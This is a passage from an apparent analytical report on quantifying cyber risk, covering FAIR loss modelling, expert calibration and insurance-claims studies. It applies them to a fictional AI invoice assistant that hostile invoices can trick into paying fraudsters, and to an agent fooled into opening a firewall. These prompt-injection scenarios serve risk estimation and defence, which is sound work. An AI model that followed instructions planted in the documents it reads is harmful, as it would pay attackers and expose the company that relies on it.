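The comparison assumes that attackers send 200 hostile invoices a year at both stages, but the Open Group's account of attackers suggests they would send more at Stage D. In that account, whether attackers act depends on how valuable they think the target is, how much effort they expect an attack to take, and how likely they think they are to get caught. Stage D makes an attack more rewarding, and also easier, because the attacker no longer has to deceive an approver.

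If the larger payout attracts five times as many attempts, the assistant receives 1,000 hostile invoices a year and the expected loss at stage D rises from $40,000 to $200,000. The expected loss then increases 500-fold from stage C to stage D, instead of 100-fold. The fivefold figure is invented, and the true increase could be smaller or larger. The number of attempts might hardly change until attackers learn that the company pays $10,000 invoices automatically.

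The standard assumes that its factors are independent, meaning that a high value for one does not make a high value for another more likely. But a higher payment limit raises both the size of a loss and the number of attempts. An analyst can deal with this by treating stages C and D as separate scenarios and making a new estimate of attack frequency for each. The estimate for stage D will be largely a guess until the assistant has run for some time with its new permissions.

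### From ranges to a loss curve

For each factor in the tree, an expert gives a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. The Open Group recommends ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, with a 5% chance that it is below the minimum and a 5% chance that it is above the maximum.

To reach such a range, the expert starts with absurdly wide limits and narrows them. To test their confidence, the expert then chooses between a bet that pays $1,000 if the true value falls within the range and a spin of a wheel that pays $1,000 nine times out of ten. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure and should widen the range, while one who prefers to bet on the range can narrow it.

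A computer then combines the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing random values many times over. For the invoice assistant, it would work like this:

1. Draw a number of hostile invoices for one imaginary year from the expert's range, for example 240.
2. Draw an acceptance rate, for example 1.5%. The expected number of frauds for that year is 240 × 1.5% = 3.6.
3. Draw the actual number of frauds, which varies by chance around 3.6. It might be 5.
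4. Draw a cost for each of the five frauds, and decide at random whether each also causes a secondary loss.
5. Add up the costs to get the total for the year.
6. Repeat this for perhaps 10,000 imaginary years, and count how many exceed each amount of money.

The result is a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability of losing more than any chosen amount, such as the company's cash in the bank.

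A simpler version shows how the ranges affect the result. It fixes the number of hostile invoices at 200 and the cost of each fraud at $10,000, so only the acceptance rate is uncertain. The table compares a company that knows the rate is 2% with one that thinks 0.2%, 2% and 20% are equally likely.

| Stage D, one year | Rate known to be 2% | Rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $148,000 |
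| Chance of any loss | 98% | 77% |
| Chance of losing more than $50,000 | 21% | 40% |
| Chance of losing more than $100,000 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Chance of losing more than $400,000 | Almost zero | 15% |

Both companies have a middle estimate of 2%, but the uncertain company's expected loss is almost four times as high. Compared with a 2% rate, a 20% rate would add $360,000 to the expected loss, while a 0.2% rate would subtract only $36,000. A forecast based only on the middle estimate would miss most of the uncertain company's expected loss.

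The analyst also has to choose how likely the values within a range are, and the standard does not say how. Suppose two analysts agree that the acceptance rate is between 0.2% and 20%. One treats every percentage in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 10.1% and an expected loss of about $202,000. The other spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.2% to 2% is as likely as 2% to 20%. This gives an average of 4.3% and an expected loss of about $86,000. The Open Group suggests the first choice when the analyst knows only the limits, but the second is at least as reasonable for a rate that could be off by a factor of ten either way. A manager who sees only the final curve would not know that the first choice more than doubles the expected loss.

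The choice of distribution matters even more for the cost of each event. The Open Group says that most losses from information systems are small but a few can be very large, and it recommends modeling them with a distribution that has a long upper tail. This recommendation does not establish how well such distributions fit recorded losses.

### Losses without an attacker

The Open Group's definition of a threat includes errors and failures, so an analyst can also model the agent's own mistakes. Suppose the assistant takes 50 actions a day and each has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. Over 250 working days, the company should expect an average of 12.5 errors, and at least one is almost certain.

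The errors may well not be independent. The same model handles every invoice, so if it misreads one supplier's new layout, it will probably misread the next invoice from that supplier too. A faulty update to the model or its instructions could affect every action until someone notices. A wrong entry in the supplier records could also cause repeated errors.

For example, suppose errors come only in batches of ten, at the same average rate. The chance of a bad day falls from 4.9% to about 0.5%, but each bad day now brings ten errors, so the expected number over a year is still 12.5. A company that reviews payments every evening might easily recover one mistaken payment but struggle to recover ten. A model that treats errors as independent would get the average right but underestimate the worst days.

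Dependence between errors also makes the error rate harder to measure. If errors are independent and the company checks 3,000 actions without finding an error, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At 50 actions a day, that would take 60 days. If errors come in batches, the same 3,000 actions are much weaker evidence, because a clean record may only mean that nothing has triggered a batch yet.

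### How FAIR's proponents apply it to agents

The FAIR Institute has adapted the method for AI under the name FAIR-AIR. The user describes the business setting, defines the scenario, quantifies it, chooses controls and then makes a decision. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* gives the example of an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. The risk is that a false or threatening email could damage an important relationship or lead to a legal claim.

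The article assumes that 0.5% of scans go wrong and says this will produce 2.5 bad emails a week. It puts the direct cost of each at $50,000 to $250,000 and the total at $6 million to $12 million a year. The arithmetic is wrong, because 0.5% of 500 scans a day is 2.5 bad emails a day, or about 650 a year if the agent works five days a week. At the stated costs, these would total $32.5 million to $162.5 million a year. Even 2.5 a week would cost up to $32.5 million a year, not $12 million.

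A larger problem is that the calculation leaves out vulnerability, which is FAIR's term for the chance that a threat event causes a loss. The 0.5% is only a threat event frequency, meaning how often the agent makes a mistake, but the article treats every mistake as a loss of at least $50,000. Most suppliers who received a garbled email would probably ignore it or ask for a correction.

The benefits of the controls are also assumptions. The FAIR Institute recommends having a person approve each email and adding some technical safeguards. It says these controls would cost $80,000 and cut the annual loss from $12 million to less than $50,000, a reduction of more than 99.5%. If the reviewer missed 10% of the bad emails, as in the invoice example, and the other safeguards caught none of those, the annual loss would still be $1.2 million.

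The article also builds on Meta's Rule of Two, saying that an agent with all three risky properties and no approval or other check has a vulnerability "approaching 1.0" to targeted prompt injection. If this were true of the invoice assistant at stage D, nearly all of the 200 hostile invoices would succeed and the loss would be about $2 million a year instead of $40,000. The FAIR Institute offers no test results to support its vulnerability figure.

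The FAIR Institute's *Manus AI Isn't the Risk, How You Use It Is* is more careful, partly because it gives no numbers. It discusses letting an agent called Manus change the rules of a company's firewall, which controls what traffic can enter the company's network. The agent might block legitimate traffic, let in malicious traffic by mistake, or open the network because an attacker tricked it. Separating these scenarios is useful because they differ in frequency and cost. The article also notes that human approval would probably prevent most of the losses but would reduce the benefit of using an agent.

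Another extension, the FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM), describes how controls affect risk and each other. Wan's *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM* applies the model's three groups of controls to agents. Loss event controls act directly on the frequency or size of losses, as the approver does at stage C. Variance management controls detect and correct departures from how things should work. For the invoice assistant, one such control might be a monthly test of whether the approver still reads the invoices. Decision support controls help managers make choices that fit the company's goals, for example by giving them good information when they set the payment limit.

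This fills a gap, because a miss rate of 10% in the first month may be 40% a year later if approval has become a habit. But Wan provides no figures, and acknowledges that there is no firm rule for when an agent's decision counts as a variance, since someone may disagree with a decision that isn't wrong. Variances are manageable to identify when an agent pays invoices, because a payment either matches a real debt or does not. They are much harder to identify when an agent negotiates with suppliers or approves credit.

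In all these examples, the inputs come from the analyst's judgement or general industry figures, such as the average cost of a stolen record. The tree helps an analyst notice what is missing, as with the supplier emails, but does not provide the missing number.

### How good experts' ranges are

Because so much depends on judgement, it matters whether experts are well calibrated, meaning that their 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. Most psychological studies find poor calibration. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time.

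Their own experiment compared 43 information technology professionals with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 40 quantities, half about the IT industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half. The experts were about as overconfident as the novices, because their ranges were closer to the truth but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

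In a FAIR model with ten inputs, an average of one true value would fall outside its estimated range if the estimators were well calibrated, compared with about five at the usual level of performance. But the experiment does not test FAIR directly, because its questions were about facts such as student numbers and its participants had no calibration training. The Open Group regards calibration as a skill that people can learn.

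Some evidence supports that view. McKenzie and colleagues describe an earlier study in which professional auditors received detailed training and then gave 98% ranges for account balances. The ranges contained the true value 93% of the time. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and attempts to reduce overconfidence have generally had only modest success. Auditors also work with account balances constantly, while nobody has much practice estimating how often an agent will follow malicious instructions in an invoice.

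Cost estimators face a similar problem. According to the US Government Accountability Office's guide *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the ranges that experts give have covered only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes, so estimators may widen them before running a simulation. FAIR analysts could do the same, although nobody knows how much to widen the ranges for agents.

De Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2023), in *Bias and noise in security risk assessments*, asked security professionals to judge realistic cases and found clear signs of overconfidence. They also found signs of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story as more likely than a general one that includes it. This is a problem for FAIR because its analysts begin by writing a specific story of loss. "A criminal who has studied our suppliers sends a false invoice just before a holiday" sounds more plausible than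 "someone sends a false invoice", but it cannot be more common because it is one case of the second.

Asking several experts should help. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, a study of four cyber security surveys with 271 participants, found that agreement with other experts is a reasonable sign of good calibration. Agreement is weaker evidence for a new kind of system, because experts who all rely on the same few reports may agree and still be wrong.

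The best test would compare many FAIR forecasts with the losses that followed. The Open Group calls a forecast accurate if the result falls within the stated range, which is easy to check for a single amount. Probabilities are harder to check because, as De Wit and colleagues point out, testing a 15% chance would take many similar cases, and security incidents are rarely similar enough.

Few published studies compare model estimates with real losses. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022) write in *A system to calculate Cyber Value-at-Risk* that cyber risk methods are rarely validated on real cases. As an illustration, they tested their own Monte Carlo model, which is not a FAIR model, on an organization that had suffered a serious incident, and they report that its predictions were representative of the actual loss. This is encouraging for estimates of the size of losses, but because they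 chose an organization that had already had an incident, the case cannot show whether the model would have given the right probability of one.

### Linking AI test scores to losses

Test results might help experts who struggle to estimate how AI affects risk. But *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, found that no existing cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models) linked its scores to concrete threats such as ransomware attacks. If a model solves 60% of the tasks, a company can't tell from that score how many more attacks to expect.

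In a later SaferAI project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to build the link. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack by criminals or states with access to AI. Each model is close to the FAIR tree and multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success, and the damage from each success. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps in an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

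For one of the nine kinds of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the factors would change if the attackers' AI could solve a particular benchmark task. The tasks came from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Each expert produced up to 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Because this took so long, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts for the other eight.

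The ransomware model had estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the factors were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure.

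The models suggested that the best AI of October 2025 increased risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, the estimated risk fell. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original estimates had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, as leaving out the 20% acceptance rate would in the invoice example. That part of the fall does not reflect a belief that AI makes attackers less dangerous.

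The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. They also say they should model extreme losses separately, because experts find it hard to account for rare disasters when they estimate an average.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare the levels of risk at which AI companies promise to add safeguards. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. Anterola and colleagues regard the FBI figure as a lower bound, and say they chose their values for attack volumes and success rates themselves, as illustrations. Such a model multiplies many factors together, and a benchmark score affects only one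 of them.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the problem in a different setting. It estimates annual liability by multiplying a benchmark failure rate by factors for prevalence, legal enforcement, the number of queries and the size of damages. Three of these five numbers are small probabilities. If each is too low by a factor of three, the estimate is too low by a factor of 27. The paper presents the calculation as a way to expose hidden assumptions and does not propose a general method for converting scores to harm.

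These projects are about attackers using AI, whereas the company with the invoice assistant is worried about its own agent. The company can test the assistant on hostile invoices, so it does not need to guess how a general hacking score affects the acceptance rate. It still has to estimate how many real attackers will try and how good they will be.

### Is a range better than a colour?

Many companies rate risks as green, amber or red. FAIR's supporters respond to criticism of their inputs by arguing that even a rough range is better than a colour. Murray and colleagues argue similarly that when experts publish numbers, others can find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates, which they cannot do with purely qualitative ratings. It is also easier to show that a number was wrong than to show that a rating of "amber" was.

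Suppose the company with the invoice assistant is at stage D and is deciding whether to pay a clerk $60,000 a year to approve payments. A red rating suggests that the company should do something, but doesn't show whether the clerk is worth the salary. If the clerk would catch 90% of the frauds, FAIR gives an expected saving of $36,000 a year at a 2% acceptance rate, and between $3,600 and $360,000 over the full range of 0.2% to 20%. Because the salary falls within that range, FAIR doesn't settle whether to hire the clerk either.

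But the calculation does show that the company needs to find out whether the acceptance rate is above about 3.3%, the point at which the clerk's salary pays for itself. The company could send the assistant 1,000 realistic hostile invoices and count how many it accepts. If it accepts 20, the true rate for invoices of that kind is probably between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the expected saving is between about $22,000 and $56,000. The clerk therefore costs more than the expected saving from this one scenario. A colour rating could not have led the company to that test, so the defence is strong in this case.

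FAIR is less defensible when people treat its estimates as findings. The supplier-email example reports a "nearly 150x return" on spending on controls, which a board would not infer from a red square on a risk matrix. The Open Group itself warns against tools that present results more precisely than their inputs justify. A range helps only if its users can see where each input came from and how much the result changes when that input does.

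No test of the assistant can measure how many hostile invoices attackers will send. If the $10,000 limit attracts 1,000 a year instead of 200, the clerk would save between $108,000 and $279,000 and would be well worth the salary.

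## Field studies of exposure and breaches in conventional IT

Attack-surface scores and FAIR estimates both depend heavily on an analyst's judgement, so neither can show by itself that more exposed systems suffer more attacks. Records from conventional IT can help test whether they do. Researchers have compared attack-surface scores with reports of software flaws, and insurers and security companies have compared firms' systems with the insurance claims those firms made.

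### Two file servers and their reported flaws

The inventors of the damage potential-effort metric tested it on two programs that serve files over the internet, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD. Manadhata, Wing and colleagues, in *Measuring the Attack Surfaces of Two FTP Daemons*, scored methods, channels and data separately:

| | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 322 | 392 |
| Channels | 1 | 1 |
| Data | 18.9 | 17.6 |

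(The paper prints 21.5 for ProFTPD's data, but the counts and weights it lists give 18.9. The order is the same either way.)

Wu-FTPD has a larger attack surface than ProFTPD on methods but a smaller one on data. Manadhata and colleagues expected Wu-FTPD to have more reported flaws because attackers exploit a flaw by reaching the method that contains it. It did have more in three databases, with one report versus none in CERT's, four versus two in MITRE's, and seven versus three in SecurityFocus's.

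This is weak support for the metric, because with only one pair of programs, a random guess would be right half the time. The three databases can list the same flaws, so they are not three independent tests. A popular program also attracts more reports than an obscure one of the same quality.

The result also depends on the weights. The researchers gave 5 points to administrator privileges, 4 to the special account that ProFTPD uses, and 3 to an ordinary user's privileges. Changing the 3 to a 1 keeps the privileges in the same order, but it cuts Wu-FTPD's method score from 392 to 273 and leaves ProFTPD's at 322. ProFTPD would then have the larger attack surface on methods, and the same flaw reports would be evidence against the metric.

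In *An Attack Surface Metric*, Manadhata and Wing describe two further kinds of test. One checks statistically whether the six attributes behind the ratios, such as a method's privileges and a channel's protocol, are good indicators of damage and effort. The other compares attack surfaces with the attacks observed on honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers. Their 2011 journal article also includes a survey of experts, which can show that the metric's components seem sensible to experienced people. Only the honeypot comparison would test the score against real attacks, and it would not measure what those attacks cost.

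### Finding the exposed code inside a program

Comparing the parts of one large program provides far more data than comparing two programs. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, 2015) compared the parts of Windows 8. When software crashes, it can produce a stack trace, a list of the pieces of code that were running at the time. If a user's activity caused the crash, a user can reach that code, and perhaps an attacker can too. The researchers therefore counted all code that appeared in such traces as part of the attack surface, including code deep inside the program that a count of direct entry points misses.

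The method selected 48.4% of Windows 8's binaries (compiled program files), and these contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. The selected binaries had about 19 times as many known vulnerabilities per binary as the rest. Theisen's *Reusing Stack Traces* summarizes a similar study of Firefox, in which 8.4% of the files contained 72.1% of the known vulnerabilities.

Part of this association may exist because Microsoft's security testers caused some of the crashes by feeding Windows malformed data, which is also a way of finding vulnerabilities. But the results support the idea that the flaws people find are concentrated in code that outsiders can reach.

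Predicting which binaries are vulnerable is much harder. Theisen and colleagues restricted an existing statistical prediction model to the code on the attack surface. The model then found 10% of the vulnerable binaries, up from 7%. About half of the binaries it flagged were vulnerable.

Munaiah and Meneely, in *Beyond the Attack Surface*, used call graphs, which record the calls between a program's functions. One of their measures is a function's average distance from the entry points. Another simulates an attacker who starts at the attack surface, follows calls at random and sometimes starts again. They tested both on FFmpeg, which converts video and audio, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic. Functions in which developers later fixed a vulnerability were closer to the attack surface than other functions in 15 of 16 FFmpeg releases and all seven Wireshark releases.

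Here too, predictions were poor despite a clear association. Only 0.67% of FFmpeg's functions had a vulnerability fix. A basic model that used a function's length and number of connections was correct for one in every 88 functions it flagged. Adding the attack-surface measures improved this to one in 64, but reduced the share of vulnerable functions the model found from 72% to 55%. A developer could use these results to decide which code to review first, but not to predict which functions an attacker will exploit.

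### Which firms have incidents and claims

A software flaw may never cause a loss. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, looked for evidence more closely tied to losses. They reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from academia, which together tested 128 variables. To be included, a study had to cover real systems facing real attackers and link security measures to an outcome that matters to an organization, such as an insurance claim or an infected network.

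Field data matter because hypothetical tests can be far too optimistic. One study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic security, invented four companies and drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random. The scheme's controls wholly or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 that could have affected the companies. But the study assumed that companies install patches on time, which they often don't, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

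Across the 18 studies, attack surface was the strongest predictor of incidents, and patching speed was the second strongest. Woods and Seymour's "attack surface" includes the number of open network ports, the complexity of a firm's systems, whether servers hide their version numbers, and even a firm's size. None of the evidence they describe uses Manadhata and Wing's formula, so the review supports the idea that exposure matters but doesn't show whether damage divided by effort is a good way to weight it.

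The largest single figure comes from the insurance broker Marsh, which compared firms' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims. Firms that used "hardening techniques", such as turning off unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to claim. Some of the other controls had much smaller associations:

| Control | Marsh's figure for the reduction in claims |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
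| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 |
| Monitoring computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Marsh tested each control separately, so each figure can include some of the benefit of a firm's other controls. For example, firms that harden their systems probably also monitor them and train their staff. If the effects were independent, a firm with all six controls would be about 144 times less likely to claim than a firm with none, but the true difference is almost certainly much smaller.

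Some of the evidence on patching comes from companies such as BitSight and SecurityScorecard, which scan the parts of a firm's network that are visible from the internet and turn the results into security scores. In a study by BitSight and Marsh, patching speed was the second-best predictor of claims between November 2018 and June 2021, after BitSight's overall score, which includes patching speed. Patching also came second in a study that used SecurityScorecard's data. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

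Which remote-access product a firm uses can matter more than how many openings its network has. Coalition found that firms with exposed devices from Fortinet, which makes equipment for remote access to company networks, were three times as likely to file a claim. BitSight found that firms using Pulse Secure's remote-access software were 2.6 times as likely to have a ransomware incident. An attack-surface score that gives every remote-access product the same weight would not reflect these differences.

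Rating companies and insurers produced many of these findings from private data, which is an obvious weakness. Woods and Seymour note that the industry studies did not go through conventional peer review and often omit details of their methods, and that a company is unlikely to publish evidence that its own product fails. They are somewhat reassured that the strongest results favour patching and careful configuration, which are hard to sell.

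### A control can work in one place and disappoint in another

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. In a Microsoft study, it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. A Google study found that authentication using a person's own device prevented 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks. Yet of the eleven controls that Marsh tested, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with claims.

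These results can all be right. A company may protect most accounts but leave out an old administrator account, which attackers then use. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers than the average Microsoft user does. Or the comparison may be misleading, since Marsh did not adjust for other differences between firms.

Forensic reports, in which investigators reconstruct how an attacker got in, support the explanation about gaps in coverage. According to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, Woods found from such reports that about half of incidents began with exploited firewalls or the virtual private networks that staff use for remote access. Stolen credentials, combined with a failure to enforce multi-factor authentication, were the root cause of around 40% to 60% of incidents. Multi-factor authentication seems to work well where companies enforce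 it.

Human approval of an agent's payments could follow the same pattern if changes to bank details need no approval, as at stage C of the invoice assistant.

### How much of the risk is size

Large organizations have more computers, customers and money, so we should expect them to have more incidents even if they are as careful as small ones. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob et al., 2017) measured this for 1,259 web hosting companies by counting how many of each company's sites appeared on lists of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, and of sites that spread malware.

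Two measures of size, the number of internet addresses and the number of domains, explained about 71% of the variation in abuse between hosting companies. The researchers then combined 15 indicators of security, such as up-to-date software and safer cookie settings, into four factors. Adding these factors raised the share explained to 76% for phishing and 74% for malware. Woods and Seymour describe the gain as only 3 percentage points, which fits malware but understates the gain for phishing.

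The 71% is so high partly because hosting companies differ enormously in size. A company with a million sites will have more phishing pages than one with a hundred, almost regardless of how well it runs them. Security accounted for 19% of the variation in phishing that size left unexplained, and 10% for malware. Among companies of the same size, an increase of one unit in the factor for web application security was associated with about 3.3 times fewer phishing sites. A company's size is a very good predictor of how much abuse it will have, but improving security is a more useful way to reduce that abuse.

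The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also found that revenue, a measure of firm size, was the most important predictor of whether a firm would make an insurance claim. Woods and Seymour therefore distinguish the attack surface a firm can reduce from the attack surface that comes with doing business. A firm can easily close an unused port, but it can't give up half its customers to reduce incidents.

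The fictional invoice assistant has both kinds of exposure. If the company receives 100,000 invoices a year, something has to read them, so that exposure comes with the business. But the company chooses to accept invoices from anyone who knows the email address and to let the assistant edit bank details. An attack-surface score that combines both kinds can rise or fall with the company's size, even if the company runs the assistant just as safely as before.

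### Why careful firms can look riskier

Firm size, for example, is a confounder because it affects both the security measures a firm takes and the incidents it suffers. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, built a causal model to deal with confounding. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, explains the model as two stages. A threat may lead to a compromise, such as a stolen password, and a compromise may lead to harm. The firm's security and exposure affect the outcome at both stages.

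Researchers cannot observe a firm's security level directly, only indicators of it, such as open ports or the controls the firm has adopted. An indicator can predict an outcome without causing it. For example, firms that used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware incidents, compared with 81% for firms without it. Multi-factor authentication does not help restore encrypted files, so the difference probably arises because firms that use it also tend to prepare better for recovery.

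Threats can reverse the apparent effect of a control. Suppose a control halves every firm's chance of an incident, but attackers target banks far more than shops, and most of the firms that buy the control are banks. With fictional numbers:

| | With the control | Without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | 90 incidents at 900 firms (10%) | 20 incidents at 100 firms (20%) |
| Shops | 1 incident at 100 firms (1%) | 18 incidents at 900 firms (2%) |
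| All firms | 91 incidents at 1,000 firms (9.1%) | 38 incidents at 1,000 firms (3.8%) |

Firms with the control have more than twice as many incidents overall as firms without it, although the control works equally well for banks and shops. Comparing firms of the same type shows its true effect.

Woods and Böhme found that simple comparisons of real data can link higher security spending, or even installing updates, to more compromises. Timing can produce the same result, because firms often increase their security budgets after an attack. When studies account for threat and exposure, however, security indicators are important in explaining how often firms are compromised, especially when a study combines several indicators.

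The hosting data show how an adjustment can change a result. Many websites run on content management systems such as WordPress, and old versions have known flaws. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues first found that hosting companies with more outdated systems had more phishing. When they adjusted for the total number of content management systems, the association with outdated ones became negative. They concluded that sites with these systems are more complex and easier to attack, not that old software is safer. They also concluded that no single indicator should count as a cause, so they combined their 15 indicators into broader factors.

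Some studies do find that precautions are associated with fewer incidents after such adjustments. Gandal and colleagues studied Israeli firms and adjusted for size, industry and use of cloud services. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic precautions, including prompt updates and two-factor authentication, was associated with a fall in the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The firms reported their own incidents and precautions, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

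The same confounding will affect records from agents. A sensible company requires human approval for its most dangerous agents and lets harmless ones run freely. If it compares the two groups, the agents with approval may well have more incidents, and the company may wrongly conclude that approval is useless. It would learn more by using a single agent that pays invoices and randomly choosing which suppliers' invoices need approval.

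### From claim rates to money

A large relative difference in claim rates can be worth little money. The insurer At-Bay reported a claims frequency of 0.19% for firms that ran their own Microsoft Exchange email servers and 0.07% for firms that used Google's cloud email. The first group was almost three times as likely to claim, but the difference is only 12 claims per 10,000 firms. If the average claim cost $200,000 (an invented figure) and the choice of email system caused the whole difference, switching would save a firm an average of $240 in claims. Moving all of the firm's email could easily cost more than that.

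Marsh's 5.58 would need a similar calculation, using the frequency and cost of claims for each kind of firm. Few researchers have data on costs. Moore writes that very few studies of harm, apart from those of share prices, use financial loss as their outcome, so it remains largely unknown how far security spending reduces losses. One exception, by von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg, analyses 493 firms that had direct costs from a cyber incident. It draws on Woods and Böhme's model, but it cannot show how firms avoid such incidents, because every firm in the data had one.

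The more recent *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025) uses machine learning and data from web crawling to predict whether a firm has a cyber incident, but not whether it makes an insurance claim or how much it loses. It tests its model on several sets of incident data and finds important differences between victims of ransomware and victims of incidents in general, so a score that predicts one kind of incident may do worse on another.

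Security scores can also leave out much of what determines damage. In *A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure*, Matsukawa analysed data from 2,014 enterprises that use Trend Micro's security products. Firms with similar scores on Trend Micro's Cyber Risk Index had very different amounts of damage. Matsukawa tries to explain this by combining exposure with attack pressure, which is how heavily attackers target a firm. This fits Woods and Böhme's model, in which security and exposure are not enough to explain damage without the threat.

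### A forecast that others can check

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) avoids some of these problems by making a narrower forecast. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a particular software vulnerability within the next 30 days. Anyone with records of attacks can check these estimates. If EPSS gives 1,000 vulnerabilities a 5% chance each, attackers should exploit about 50 of them in the following month. If they exploit 200, the estimates were much too low.

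A useful test of vulnerability scores measures what share of the exploited vulnerabilities had high scores, and how many others a company would have to patch to cover them. Measuring how often forecasts are right is not enough, because exploitation is rare. Woods and Seymour cite an estimate that attackers ever exploit only around 5% of known vulnerabilities. Someone who predicted that none would ever be exploited would be right about 95% of the time, but that prediction wouldn't help a company decide what to patch.

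EPSS estimates the chance that a vulnerability will be exploited somewhere in the world, not the loses that would follow. A vulnerability with a 90% chance of exploitation may be harmless to a company that does not use the software. To estimate its own risk, a company that does use it would also need to know whether attackers can reach its copy and what they could do next.

A similar forecast for agents would be valuable but harder to make. A software vulnerability has an entry in a public catalogue and exists in every copy of the affected version. Prompt injection is less uniform because an attacker can reword a malicious invoice in many ways, and two companies using the same model may give it different instructions and tools. Forecasters could group attacks by type and record how often each appears, but they would need many companies to report attempts as well as successful frauds.

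### What carries over to agents

None of the 18 studies in Woods and Seymour's review quantifies the risk of an agent, but some of their results depend on mechanisms that also apply to agents. Attackers need a way in, so closing unneeded openings should reduce risk. More activity gives attackers more opportunities, so comparisons between agents should adjust for exposure. These are reasons to trust an attack-surface ranking when two versions of an assistant do the same work and one has fewer permissions.

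The finding that patching matters transfers less well to AI agents. Woods and Seymour warn that past results may not hold when attackers change their methods. They note that none of the controls in their review would stop a faked video of a company's leader, for example, because the attacker doesn't need to break into the network. A malicious invoice doesn't require a break-in either. The invoice assistant can have every update installed and still follow the attacker's text, so patching, the second-best predictor of incidents in conventional IT, may be a poor predictor of this kind of fraud.

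These studies also don't estimate how much money a control for agents would save. Even if human approval cut an agent's fraud losses to a fifth, an effect about as large as Marsh's figure for hardening, the saving would depend on how much the company would lose without that approval.

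## What recorded cyber losses show about loss forecasts

Analysts can estimate what a company would lose without a security control from the cost of past incidents, and researchers now have records of tens of thousands. These records are a fair guide to ordinary losses but a poor guide to the rare incidents that cause much of the total loss.

### Where the records come from

Many US laws require organizations to disclose leaks of personal data, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit, collects reports of them. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) analysed 2,253 breaches from its list. The list gives the number of records exposed but not the cost. It also omits incidents that expose no personal data, such as an attack that stops a factory.

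Commercial databases contain losses found in court cases, company filings and news reports. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) identified 994 cyber losses in a database of operational losses, which come from failures of people, processes and systems. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared the Clearinghouse's list with two commercial databases. The larger, from the data company Advisen, held 111,253 incidents but gave the cost of 5,789, about 5%. The other, from the software company SAS, leaves out losses below $100,000.

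Insurers have records of what they paid on cyber claims. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 US claims from 2019 to October 2025, of which 38,181 led to recorded losses. But claims data leave out uninsured losses, and they count a loss above the policy's limit as equal to the limit. The study also excludes claims on which the insurer paid nothing, usually because the loss was smaller than the deductible, the part the customer pays.

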